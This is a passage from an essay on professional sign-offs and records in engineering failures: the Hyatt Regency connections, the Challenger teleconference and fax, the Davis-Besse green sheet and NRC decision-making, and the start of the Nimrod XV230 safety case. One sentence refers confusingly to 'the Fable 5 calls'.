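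Duncan also told the architects that the two-rod connection was safe, without having done the calculations needed to know. The architects had specifically asked for a review of the atrium design. According to the findings against Gillum, he failed to carry one out and misled them and the owner about it. To an outsider, these unsupported assurances would have looked much like any others.

The city's codes office had approved plans that showed one continuous rod. When the Bureau asked about the review and modification of the walkways' design, the city attorney supplied six pages of handwritten review notes and the summary of a meeting with the architects. Both documents concerned how long the steel would survive a fire. The city's records therefore showed that it had paid careful attention to a real hazard, in a design that the builders later altered.

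There may have been another warning. The architect's daily log for 30 October 1979 records a report that fitters were refusing to work on the fourth-floor walkway because of a comment by a team inspecting the atrium's connections. The entry, as Marshall and colleagues give it, includes neither the comment nor the name of the person who made it. The inspectors may have been worried about something else, but the safety concern was serious enough to stop work, and this secondhand mention is the only record left of it.

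### What Gillum's seal committed him to

In February 1984 the Missouri board that licenses engineers began proceedings against Duncan, Gillum and the firm. A state commission heard evidence for 27 days and issued a 442-page decision. The board revoked all three licences, and in January 1988 the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations.

Gillum argued that engineers customarily rely on the fabricator to design connections. The court said that custom could not override the state's licensing statute, and that by sealing the plans Gillum had accepted responsibility for the engineering of the whole project, including the connections, "whether he in fact designs them himself or not". Rechtien writes that custom may have shifted the practical work to the fabricator, but not the legal responsibility.

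The commission also faulted Gillum's own conduct, so the case against him did not rest only on the rule about seals. It called it gross negligence that he had sealed a structural drawing without reviewing it or making sure that somebody else had. It treated his refusal to accept responsibility for the entire engineering project as a separate instance of unprofessional conduct.

Unlike an ordinary sign-off, a Missouri engineer's seal made the signer answerable largely regardless of what he had done himself. This is a strong reply to the problem of many hands, because the board could hold Gillum to account without establishing whether Duncan, Havens or the technician should have caught the error. The board also did not have to prove that a particular act caused the collapse, because the court held that causation does not matter in a disciplinary case.

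Gillum was fully liable from the day he sealed the plans, but his seal did not lead anyone to do the missing calculation, and the connection stayed as weak as before. A rule like this works only if engineers act differently because they expect to be held to it, and Gillum evidently did not think it applied to him. Rechtien also suspects that the scale of the disaster influenced the court, whose opinion mentions the danger of the walkways several times. A board that found the same omissions in a building still standing might have been more lenient.

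The current Missouri statute, in FindLaw's *Personal seal, how used*, lets engineers limit their responsibility by attaching a signed statement that specifies which documents the seal covers and disclaims the rest. Gillum stamped the structural drawings without any qualification. A statement excluding the connections would have protected him. It might also have protected the people in the lobby, because Havens could hardly have read it and still believed that G.C.E. had designed the connections.

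### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The space shuttle Challenger's boosters came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. Morton Thiokol made the boosters in Utah. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract, and Marshall's managers reported to the officials who ran the shuttle programme and approved each launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, reconstructed the telephone discussion on the evening before the launch from the testimony of Thiokol and NASA participants.

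On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch pad could fall to 18 degrees Fahrenheit overnight. A later forecast gave 26 degrees (about −3 degrees Celsius) for the planned launch at 9:38 the next morning. The coldest previous flight, a year earlier, had launched with its O-rings at 53 degrees and had the worst case of gas blowing past the first ring. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to move into a gap. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol specialist on the seals, compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

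The first call was at 5:45 pm Eastern time. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, on the same call, heard only questions that needed looking into. Lovingood wanted to alert Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from Houston. Reinartz told the Commission that he decided not to take the matter to Aldrich's level.

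The second call began at 8:45 pm, with charts, some handwritten, that Thiokol had faxed to the NASA centres. Engineers went through the history of O-ring damage, and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, gave their conclusion that the shuttle should not launch with the O-rings below 53 degrees. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, then asked Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the booster programme, for his view. Kilminster said that, given the engineers' advice, he could not recommend a launch either.

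The NASA managers challenged the evidence with some reason, because gas had also blown past a seal on a flight at 75 degrees, which suggested that cold was not the only cause. Boisjoly answered that the damage on the cold flight was much worse, but when asked to quantify his concern, he had no data to do so. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

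At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the caucus lasted half an hour, with the telephone on mute. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until, as Boisjoly recalled, it was clear nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the final decision. Boisjoly testified that none of the engineers in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

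Lund later told the Commission why he had changed his mind. Thiokol usually had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening his team was trying to prove that the booster would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. With the burden of proof reversed, inconclusive data that would normally have been a reason to wait could be used to support a launch.

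Accounts differ on how much NASA influenced Thiokol's reversal. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said the NASA managers' remarks had made little difference to him. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against its own engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Hardy's promise not to overrule Thiokol may have unintentionally added to the pressure, since it left the company's recommendation as the only obstacle to launch.

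When the line reopened at about 11 pm, Kilminster read from a handwritten notepad and made a case for launching. Thiokol now said the effects of temperature were a concern but the data were inconclusive. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed or had further comments, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly still disagreed but thought he had done all he could. The people at NASA had not heard the argument in Utah, and Hardy later said he would not have recommended a launch if he had known the engineers were still opposed.

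### What the fax left out

Hardy asked Thiokol to put its recommendation in writing and fax it to Kennedy and Marshall. Mulloy asked for a copy too. Kilminster signed the sheet. It arrived at 11:45 pm at Kennedy, where Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative for the boosters, collected it.

McDonald had argued for a delay. While his colleagues caucused, he told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had told them to fly outside the conditions the motor was qualified for. Witnesses testified that someone had asked him to sign the recommendation. Mulloy knew nothing of this and said it would have been unusual, because Kilminster signed all the flight readiness papers.

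NASA had a better record of Thiokol's approval than the Kansas City telephone call had left. Thiokol sent a written recommendation the same night, signed by Kilminster, who had the authority to give it. The sheet set out the company's final position and the reasons for it. It left out the engineers' recommendation of three hours earlier, the managers' reversal of it, and the engineers' continuing opposition to the launch. A reader who had not been on that night's call could easily have taken Kilminster's signature for the agreement of the whole company.

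Thiokol had also put its objection in writing. It sent its charts to the NASA centres before the caucus, and the Commission describes the advice against launching as a written recommendation. NASA therefore had both the engineers' case for waiting and the managers' case for flying that night, but only the managers' case is known to have been passed on.

Shortly before midnight, Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich. They discussed the ice on the launch pad and the booster recovery ships, which rough seas had driven off station. They apparently did not mention the O-rings, although they had just discussed them for more than two hours. Mulloy later explained that no launch rule covered the joint's temperature, so he needed no waiver, and he considered the issue resolved at his own level.

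| Official | Position | What he heard about the objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| William Lucas | Director of the Marshall center, outside the launch decision chain | At 5 am, that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it |
| Arnold Aldrich | Manager of the shuttle programme | Nothing |
| Jesse Moore | NASA's associate administrator for space flight | Nothing |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director | Nothing |
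| Smith | Director of the Kennedy Space Center | Nothing |

Lucas learned a little more than the others. He knew that some people at Thiokol had at first recommended against launching below 53 degrees, but Reinartz had told him that Thiokol and Marshall now agreed unanimously. He had also seen the sheet signed by Kilminster. Hardy had requested the signature so that NASA would have Thiokol's advice in writing. Lucas passed nothing on. When Rogers asked why the 53-degree recommendation had not worried him enough to tell Moore or Aldrich, Lucas cited the signed sheet.

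Challenger broke up 73 seconds after it lifted off on 28 January, and its crew of seven died.

### Would a better record have stopped the launch?

The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts, and Thomas said the same of himself. Both spoke after the accident, when it would have been very hard to say anything else.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster. In her view, nobody had to break the rules for Challenger to fly. Over several years, engineers and managers had found damage to the O-rings, analysed it, and accepted it through the official procedures as a tolerable risk. Each acceptance made the next one easier, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. On the night before the launch, people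 applied their usual standards, including the expectation that an engineer who wanted to stop a flight should have supporting data. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* draws on her conclusions in its account of the teleconference.

Some of the Commission's own evidence supports her. It found that NASA had followed the formal steps of the readiness review. Mulloy had the authority to waive a launch constraint over the O-rings, and he did so for six flights in a row. The booster project did not class the seal erosion as an anomaly, so the erosion never entered the system that would have brought it to Aldrich's office. The certificate of flight readiness that Kilminster signed on 9 January did not mention the O-rings, and neither did the several inches of paperwork from the complete chain of reviews.

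The engineers had also put their concerns in writing. In an earlier memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, Boisjoly warned that without immediate action the company stood "in jeopardy of losing a flight". Below his name is the line "Concurred by", with his manager's name. The shuttle continued to fly, even though the memo stated the danger clearly and a second person had put his name to it.

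Aldrich's testimony poses a difficulty for Vaughan. He said that the programme's requirements plainly called for critical problems to go to him, and through him to Moore. By that account, Marshall's managers broke a rule. But Aldrich also supposed that they had not thought the concern significant enough to report. In that case, much as Vaughan argues, whether the rule applied depended on a judgement of significance that years of accepting damaged seals had shaped.

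Her argument is most convincing for Mulloy and Reinartz. They had the charts and had listened to the objection for hours, so they would have learned little about the evidence from a fuller record, though they could have learned what the engineers thought after the caucus. The argument is weaker for Aldrich, Moore and Thomas, because nobody knows how they would have weighed an objection that never reached them. Lucas's case is the closest to a test of her argument. He was reassured when he heard the 53-degree figure, but the people who gave it to him also told him that everyone now agreed.

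If a rule had automatically sent Aldrich and Moore every recommendation against launch, even one later withdrawn, Marshall would not have decided which were significant enough to pass on. Aldrich and Moore could then have received the engineers' charts that night along with Kilminster's fax, and could have asked Thiokol why the fax contradicted the charts. Requiring more forms would probably not have helped much if the same managers had filled them in.

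## Davis-Besse: what a sign-off sheet proved and what the regulator left unwritten

Nobody outside NASA had to approve the Challenger launch, but an outside regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can order the owner of an American nuclear plant to shut down a reactor. In autumn 2001 the NRC's staff had to decide whether the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio could safely keep running into the new year. The part that worried them could be inspected thoroughly only with the reactor shut down, so they depended on what the owner, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, told them in letters, meetings and phone calls.

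FirstEnergy kept a sheet showing which of its managers had approved its first letter. A jury and a panel of NRC judges later reached opposite conclusions about whether one of those managers had knowingly misled the regulator. The NRC documented its own decision less well. It let the reactor run and gave no rationale for more than a year.

### A hole in the reactor's lid

The reactor vessel at Davis-Besse contains nuclear fuel and cooling water. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. An 80-ton carbon steel lid, called the reactor vessel head, closes the top of the vessel. It is 18 feet across and 6 inches thick. Vertical tubes called nozzles pass through the lid and carry the drive mechanisms for the control rods. If a nozzle cracks, water can seep out, and the boric acid in it corrodes carbon steel.

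On 7 March 2002, with the reactor shut down, FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in its head. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report to Congress by the federal government's auditors, the acid had eaten through all the carbon steel and reached a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining, which was not designed to hold back pressure, had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had given way, cooling water would have escaped from the reactor. If the backup systems had then failed too, the core would probably have melted. GAO called the incident the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

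The corrosion had probably been going on for several years, so people at the plant had several chances to notice it. Inspectors look for a leaking nozzle by checking for boric acid deposits where it meets the head. At Davis-Besse, joints above the head, called flanges, had also leaked over the years and dropped boric acid onto it. These old deposits could hide a new leak, and engineers could attribute any boric acid they saw to the flanges. To judge an inspection, the NRC needed to know how much of the head the inspectors had been able to see and how clean it was.

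### What the NRC asked, and what the law required in reply

After cracked nozzles turned up at another plant, the NRC sent Bulletin 2001-01, dated 3 August 2001, to the operators of all pressurised water reactors, including Davis-Besse. They had 30 days to answer its questions. In item 1.d, the NRC asked them to describe their inspections of the nozzles and head over the past four years, including anything that had limited those inspections. The NRC also wanted Davis-Besse and similar plants to inspect their nozzles thoroughly by 31 December or justify running without an inspection.

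Answers like these fall under section 50.9 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which requires the information that a licence holder gives the NRC to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". A company can break this rule by leaving something out, even without meaning to deceive anybody. An answer to item 1.d would be incomplete if it described three inspections correctly but omitted that old deposits had blocked the view.

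Section 50.5 covers individuals, including employees who hold no NRC licence, but only if their misconduct was deliberate. The NRC could hold FirstEnergy responsible for an inaccurate letter without establishing who knew it was inaccurate, but to punish an employee for it, the agency had to prove that the employee knew.

### Serial Letter 2731 and the green sheet

FirstEnergy's first answer to the bulletin was Serial Letter 2731. *Post-Trial Brief of David Geisen* (2009) gives a detailed account of how the letter was prepared. Geisen managed the plant's design engineering group, and his lawyers wrote the brief to persuade NRC judges to rule for him. They cite testimony and exhibits throughout, but they naturally chose the evidence that helped him.

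By this account, a group of engineers drafted the letter, and a consultant named Rodney Cook coordinated their work. Cook, Prasoon Goyal and Andrew Siemaszko were responsible for item 1.d. Goyal, the plant's expert on this kind of cracking, had helped with the first of the last three inspections of the head, in 1996, and had watched a videotape of the second, in 1998. Siemaszko had taken part in the third inspection and in cleaning the head in 2000, and now had primary responsibility for the head.

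On the Fable 5 calls and in Kilminster's fax, the people passing on the conclusion had not done the analysis. The people who wrote item 1.d knew much more, but the letter was still inaccurate. Tracing a conclusion to a knowledgeable author is therefore useful only if the author also reports what they know. The NRC's staff later concluded that Siemaszko had made material false statements and barred him from nuclear work. He contested the order, and NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2006) deals with part of that dispute.

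The drafting group emailed versions of the letter to one another between 8 and 27 August. Geisen's lawyers say that he received none of those emails and that nobody told him of any disagreement about the wording. He first saw the letter on 28 August, when he received the final draft. It came with a "green sheet", which FirstEnergy's managers signed to record their concurrence, and he signed that sheet twice.

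| Signature | Date | What Geisen says he checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As manager of design engineering | 28 August 2001 | That the letter made sense given what he knew, and that the contributors had reviewed it, agreed and signed |
| For Steven Moffitt, director of engineering | 30 August 2001 | That the managers who reported to Moffitt had reviewed and approved it |

Both times, Geisen was largely checking that other people had signed. Moffitt was Geisen's supervisor, so one of the approvals Geisen had to confirm on 30 August was his own, given two days earlier. On Geisen's account, the director's signature added no second reading of the letter, although the sheet showed approvals from both a manager and a director.

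Geisen does not claim to have compared the letter with the inspection records on either occasion. Moffitt apparently did not expect him to, since he wanted his managers to concentrate on the big picture and leave the details to others. That is a common way to run an engineering department, but item 1.d was about details such as the limits of past inspections. Once the drafters had omitted those limits, none of the checks Geisen describes was likely to catch the omission.

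### From the letter to the teleconference

FirstEnergy and the NRC continued to discuss the reactor through the autumn. The agency's lawyers set out their case in Clark, Ghasemian and Sexton (2009), *NRC Staff Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, which, like Geisen's brief, is a party's argument and not a ruling. They alleged inaccuracies or omissions on six occasions:

- Serial Letter 2731
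- a teleconference with NRC staff on 3 October 2001
- a briefing for the technical assistants who advise the NRC's commissioners
- Serial Letter 2735
- Serial Letter 2744
- a meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises the NRC

Clark and her colleagues described two kinds of impediment to the inspections that Geisen allegedly knew about. Inspectors had limited access to the head, and boric acid deposits were in their way. FirstEnergy could have corrected the first letter on any of the later occasions, but in the staff's view, each later statement was also inaccurate or incomplete.

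The wording of the letters was on record, but the staff had to show what part Geisen had played in producing them. For the teleconference, the staff had to establish what he had actually said. A written confirmation of the call, like the one missing from the Hyatt Regency dispute, would have helped here too. It would also have given Geisen, or a colleague who knew the inspection history better, a chance to correct any mistake before the NRC relied on it.

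### What the staff said Geisen knew

On 4 January 2006 the NRC's staff barred Geisen from the nuclear industry for five years, with immediate effect. A federal indictment followed on 19 January. In the NRC's proceeding, Geisen agreed that certain statements he had made to the agency were false. The main remaining question was whether he had known they were false when he made them.

The staff had no confession, so they tried to show that Geisen had received too much information for his mistakes to be honest. During the refuelling shutdown of 2000, he had seen photographs of boric acid running out of openings near the head, joined a discussion of how to clean it, and authorised the use of hot water. In the nine months before the bulletin, Goyal copied him on emails and trip reports about nozzle cracking at other plants and about inspecting the head. In June 2001 Geisen approved a memo containing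 Goyal's recommendation about inspecting the head.

The staff also cited an email that Geisen received on 11 August 2001, while the drafting group was working on the letter. According to the email, "we cannot clean our head thru the mouse holes" (the small openings through which workers reached it), and an engineer wanted three large holes cut for inspection and cleaning. They also cited a contractor's report dated 14 September, which Geisen had reviewed. The report described boric acid deposits of considerable depth that had remained at the top centre of the head when the 2000 shutdown ended.

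The contractor's report did not exist when Geisen signed the green sheet, so it could not show that he knew Serial Letter 2731 was wrong. It could, however, count against him for anything he told the NRC after reading it. Clark and her colleagues seem to have organised their case with this in mind, since for several of the later occasions they set out the additional information Geisen had obtained by then.

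### The reply: receiving is not knowing

Geisen's lawyers accused the staff of confusing inference with imputation. Inferring that someone knew a fact means reasoning from evidence about that person. Imputing knowledge means treating the person as knowing whatever reached them, or whatever their subordinates knew, whether or not they took it in. The lawyers accepted that imputation was a sensible way to judge a company and said it made FirstEnergy's liability easy to understand. But the staff had accused Geisen personally of lying, so they had to prove what he understood when he signed.

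They supported the argument with figures. Geisen supervised about 42 people and received 15 to 40 emails a day, along with three or four trip reports a month. Over nine months, that comes to roughly 3,000 to 7,500 emails. Geisen cites eight staff exhibits for the emails and trip reports from Goyal. He had told his staff to mark anything urgent "action needed" or something similar, and Goyal had not marked any of these that way. Geisen was never their main recipient, and there was no evidence that he had replied to any of them or discussed them with Goyal.

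This answer is reasonable for any single copied email but weaker for the June memo, because Geisen approved that memo. If his approval did not mean that he had absorbed a short memo from his own group, it is hard to say what FirstEnergy could infer from his signature on the green sheet, or what the NRC could have inferred from it.

Geisen's lawyers had another argument, which does not depend on whether he read the emails. Geisen said he believed that the hot water had worked and that the head was clean by the end of the 2000 shutdown. If he believed this, he could have remembered the photographs and all of Goyal's emails about how hard the head was to clean, and still thought the letter was accurate. The email of 11 August fits this argument less well, because he received it 17 days before he signed the letter, and its writer said the plant could not clean the head through the existing holes.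 But if he thought the head was already clean, he might have taken the email as a request for better access next time.

One document, John Martin's record of an interview with Geisen, seemed to prove directly that Geisen had known. Two of the three NRC judges gave it no weight. They accepted that Martin was a credible author, but found his document "irrefutably inconsistent" with the other evidence about what Geisen was doing in August 2001.

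### A conviction and a ruling in his favour

The rulings reached opposite conclusions. NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011), the last decision in the table, reviews most of the others.

| Who decided | The question | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal jury in Ohio | Whether Geisen was guilty on five counts | Guilty on three, not guilty on two |
| Federal appeals court, 2010 | Whether the conviction should stand | Upheld |
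| NRC licensing board, August 2009 | Whether the staff had proved that he knew | Two judges to one for Geisen; ban set aside |
| NRC commissioners, August 2010 | Whether to overturn the board | Upheld |
| NRC licensing board, March 2011 | Whether the NRC should pay his legal costs | Refused |

The three criminal counts, for concealing a material fact and making false statements to the NRC, concerned essentially the same communications as the ban. In May 2008 the trial judge sentenced Geisen to three years' probation, with a condition that kept him out of the nuclear power industry. When the board set aside the NRC's five-year ban, more than three and a half years of it had passed.

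The standard of proof cannot explain why the staff lost before the board after prosecutors had won at trial, because the prosecutors had the harder test. They had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the staff only had to show that Geisen had more likely than not known.

Part of the explanation is that the case was close and depended on whether people believed Geisen. The trial judge called it a "close case" when he considered whether to set the verdict aside. The board's majority credited the staff with an "abundance of circumstantial evidence" but did not think it proved knowledge. The dissenting judge, Roy Hawkens, thought it did. He relied on documents that, he said, Geisen admitted having read, closely reviewed, discussed or approved. Several of these were more than messages copied to a busy man, so the dissent is harder to answer than the general argument from copied emails.

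The staff had also asked the board to treat the jury's verdict as settling what Geisen knew about Serial Letter 2744, but the majority decided that the verdict did not bind the board. One good reason for such caution is that American courts can in some cases let a jury convict a person who deliberately avoided learning the truth. Such a verdict would not show that the person actually knew the truth, which Geisen's lawyers said the NRC's staff had to prove.

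The two appeals did not resolve the conflict, because neither was a fresh trial. An appeals court will generally uphold a conviction if a reasonable jury could have reached it. The commissioners reviewed the board's decision in a similar way. They had "no doubt" that the board could have found that Geisen knowingly misled the NRC, but said this was no reason to reverse its decision. In 2010 the court and the commissioners therefore upheld opposite findings about much the same statements.

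Geisen then asked the NRC to pay more than $250,000 towards his legal costs. The board refused, mainly because the law on such payments did not cover his kind of proceeding. It added that a reasonable person could have thought the staff's case correct, but its members also had misgivings about how the staff had handled it. Hawkens, who would have upheld the charge, pointed out that the staff had ample time to hear Geisen before barring him. The commissioners wanted to know how criminal and regulatory cases interfere with each other. In Vietti-Cook (2010), *Staff Requirements*, their secretary told the agency's lawyers to review the question and analyse any policy changes needed.

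Nobody disputed that Geisen had signed the green sheet. His signature proved that he had received the final draft and let it go forward, but not what he knew, because the sheet did not tie it to any particular check. If FirstEnergy had printed a line beside each name, such as "I have compared the answer to item 1.d with the inspection records", Geisen would have had to make the comparison, have somebody else make it, or sign a statement he knew was untrue. Any of these would have made the later dispute much shorter, and the first two might have prevented it.

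Jack Gillum's seal on the Hyatt Regency drawings made him responsible for the connections whether or not he had checked them. The NRC could not treat Geisen's signature the same way, because deliberate misconduct depends on what a person knew. Holding people responsible for whatever they sign is easier to enforce, but requiring proof of what they knew seems fairer to a manager whose own engineers misinformed him.

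### How the reactor kept running until February

FirstEnergy did not want to shut down by 31 December. It had scheduled a refuelling shutdown for the end of March 2002 and asked to inspect the nozzles then. The NRC's staff drafted an order that would have closed the plant. After much discussion, the two sides agreed on a shutdown in the middle of February.

Mid-February is almost exactly halfway between the two dates, which is where two negotiators would end up if they split the difference. The midpoint could also be a coincidence, or there may have been a technical reason for it. Ruling out a simple compromise requires a record of the reasoning.

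GAO went looking for one. Its auditors read the agency's internal emails, notes and briefing slides, and asked whether the basis for the decision was clear, persuasive and defensible to an outsider. They found that the NRC had no guidance written specifically for deciding whether to shut a plant down. The staff had instead borrowed a guide intended for requests to change a plant's licence, known as Regulatory Guide 1.174. Under this guide, a proposed change should meet five principles:

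1. It complies with the current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption or a change to the rules.
2. It preserves defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small.
5. The owner monitors its effects.

The staff at first decided that several of these safety factors were not met, and considered ordering a shutdown. The NRC then let the plant keep running. GAO could not tell whether the staff had later concluded that the factors were met, or how they had reached that conclusion. With so little documentation, GAO concluded that it "could not judge whether the agency's decision was reasonable".

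The staff's estimate of the risk is still on record, but GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, found substantial problems with it and thought it understated the danger. The staff had not analysed the estimate's uncertainty, which the consultants believed would have been large enough to make the figure of questionable value. Even as it stood, the estimate was higher than the risk the NRC generally accepts.

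There is a case for the staff's decision. Risk figures of this kind usually express the chance of an accident per year, and the extension from 31 December to mid-February lasted about six and a half weeks, or roughly an eighth of a year. A yearly risk that is too high to accept permanently might be tolerable for that long. But the argument works only if the yearly figure is roughly right, and the staff's information about the head came largely from FirstEnergy. If the staff did reason this way, they should have said so in a dated memo before accepting the February date.

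The NRC provided its rationale more than a year after the decision, when FirstEnergy had already found the cavity. The people explaining the decision may have been sincere, but it is very hard to reconstruct what you thought before you knew the outcome. The delay also made it harder to determine how FirstEnergy's inaccurate letters had affected the decision. The regulator's record should have shown which of the company's claims the staff had relied on, and which they would have wanted to check.

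The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), a group that campaigns against nuclear power, used the NRC's internal records to accuse the agency of knowingly and deliberately breaking its own policies. It claimed that many staff members and managers had worried about safety at the plant. GAO studied similar material and found only that the staff had not always followed their guidance, which could have resulted from haste or confusion. Without a clear record, the NRC could not easily rebut the more serious charge.

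### What the inspectors saw

The NRC also had resident inspectors at the plant, who knew that boric acid had collected on the head and clogged air monitors. During the 2000 shutdown, someone showed one of them a photograph of rust and boric acid on the head. The inspectors did not realise that these signs could point to a serious problem, so they did not fully report them to NRC colleagues, some of whom might have understood their significance.

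NRC officials told GAO that a fuller report would not necessarily have changed anything, because the agency would have acted only if it had considered the signs a significant safety concern. They may be right, but they were assuming that the specialists would have judged the signs as the inspectors did. As at NASA's Marshall center, people close to the problem decided it was not important enough to pass on, so those better placed to judge never got the chance. The NRC had also rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" during the years when the reactor head was probably corroding, which led to fewer inspections and questions.

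The photographs also complicate the case against Geisen. The staff argued that the pictures he saw in 2000 should have alarmed him, and with hindsight he agreed. But an NRC inspector had looked at a picture of the same head during the same shutdown without raising an alarm. That makes an honest mistake by Geisen more plausible, though it doesn't excuse a manager who later described the inspections to a regulator.

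### The NRC's objections

GAO made five recommendations, and the NRC rejected two: that it develop more ways to spot safety problems early, and that it write guidance for shutdown decisions. GAO repeated both recommendations.

The NRC had already defended its use of Regulatory Guide 1.174 as appropriate in a letter, which NIRS (2003) disputed when it wrote to the agency's chairman in June 2003. The agency's position makes some sense, since the guide lists things that anybody deciding whether to close a reactor would want to consider, and no set of instructions can cover every defect. GAO's finding about documentation is harder to answer, because a regulator can write down its reasons whichever guide it uses.

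The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, had been more severe in December 2002. The office concluded that the NRC had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. It also thought the NRC had come to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman at the time, disputed these conclusions and defended his staff.

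The Inspector General's criticism about the burden of proof resembles Robert Lund's account of the night before the Challenger launch, in which his engineers had to prove that the booster would fail. FirstEnergy was supposed to justify running without an inspection. If the staff instead needed proof of a crack before ordering a shutdown, the plant could keep running because nobody had looked for one.

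### Later remedies and the recording of dissent

After Davis-Besse, the NRC required plants to examine their reactor heads more thoroughly. It trained its inspectors to recognise signs of boric acid corrosion, and revised its guidance on inspections and on following up owners' commitments. By March 2004, more than half of its planned actions were still incomplete. The planned actions were mostly remedies for corrosion, and GAO complained that the agency had no plans to change how it decides whether to shut down a plant.

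The NRC has also created formal ways for its employees to record disagreement. Under its non-concurrence process, introduced in 2006, an employee asked to concur in a draft document can refuse and give written reasons, which managers must answer before they issue the document. An employee who objects to a position the agency has already taken can file a differing professional opinion, or DPO. A panel then studies the objection and reports to a senior manager, who decides. If Thiokol's engineers had had something like the non-concurrence process in 1986, their objection might have been sent with Kilminster's fax.

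*NRC's Decision Making*, a post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the agency, describes a case handled under the second procedure. The NRC had allowed the Palo Verde plant in Arizona to run one of its reactors for up to 21 days, and later up to 62, with an emergency diesel generator out of service. Pruett, an NRC employee of nearly 25 years, argued that these approvals departed from the agency's regulations, procedures and practices. The panel reported that its members did not all agree that the staff should have approved the requests.

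UCS objects that the panel was weighted against Pruett, because management chose three of its members and only one came from his list of candidates. That is a fair concern about who wins the dispute, but the resulting record is still much better than anything GAO found for Davis-Besse. A later reader can learn that an experienced employee objected, why he did, and that the people who reviewed his reasons disagreed among themselves.

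A DPO like Pruett's comes after the decision. At Davis-Besse, a staff member who thought the draft shutdown order was right would have done more good by objecting before the agency accepted the February date. The non-concurrence process would suit such an early objection, but it requires a draft that someone can refuse to sign. If managers settle a matter in conversation and write down their reasons later, a dissenter has no document to object to when the decision is made.

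## Nimrod XV230: a safety case and its independent sign-off

QinetiQ, a defence technology company, signed off BAE Systems' work on the safety case for the UK Ministry of Defence's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft without having read any of BAE's reports. BAE, the manufacturer, did most of the work, a project team inside the Ministry managed it, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Having an independent adviser made the check look stronger than the one at FirstEnergy, where the company's own managers signed the green sheet. The Ministry was responsible for the airworthiness of its own aircraft, so no outside regulator had to accept the result.

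On 2 September 2006, Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to find out who was responsible. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he had earlier represented survivors at the inquiry into the Herald of Free Enterprise ferry disaster. He published *The Nimrod Review* on 28 October 2009. In its executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reproduces as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

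### Fuel beside a hot pipe

XV230 had just refuelled in the air when it caught fire. Enemy forces near the crash site cut the examination short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, but investigators had photographs and crucial recording equipment. An RAF Board of Inquiry spent seven months on the evidence. Britain's air accident investigators and the US Air Force Safety Center confirmed its main conclusions.

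Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the fire started when fuel reached a duct carrying very hot air, which ran through a compartment beside one of the fuel tanks. He was less certain where the fuel came from. He thought it had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and that the next most likely source was a leaking fuel coupling. He thought it much less likely that a failed hot-air duct had damaged a coupling.

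The danger built up over about 20 years of design work. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original Cross-Feed duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added a cooling unit (the SCP) with its own hot-air duct in about 1979, and permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. BAE Systems is the successor to both companies, so the designs it examined for the safety case were ones it had inherited. Engineers who assess modifications one at a time can easily miss a danger that arises from their combination, which is a good reason to require a safety case for the whole aircraft.

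### What BAE left unfinished

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft, although work on the Nimrod safety case had begun in 2001. The engineers had to identify the hazards that could cause a catastrophe, assess them and reduce the risks. BAE carried out the first two phases of the work, and the Ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team carried out the third, which ended in 2005.

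BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Broadly, an open hazard still needs engineering work, and an unclassified hazard has no risk rating yet. At least one hazard was both, so the share with either gap was between 40 percent and just under 70 percent. For many of these hazards, BAE offered only a vague recommendation that somebody do further work.

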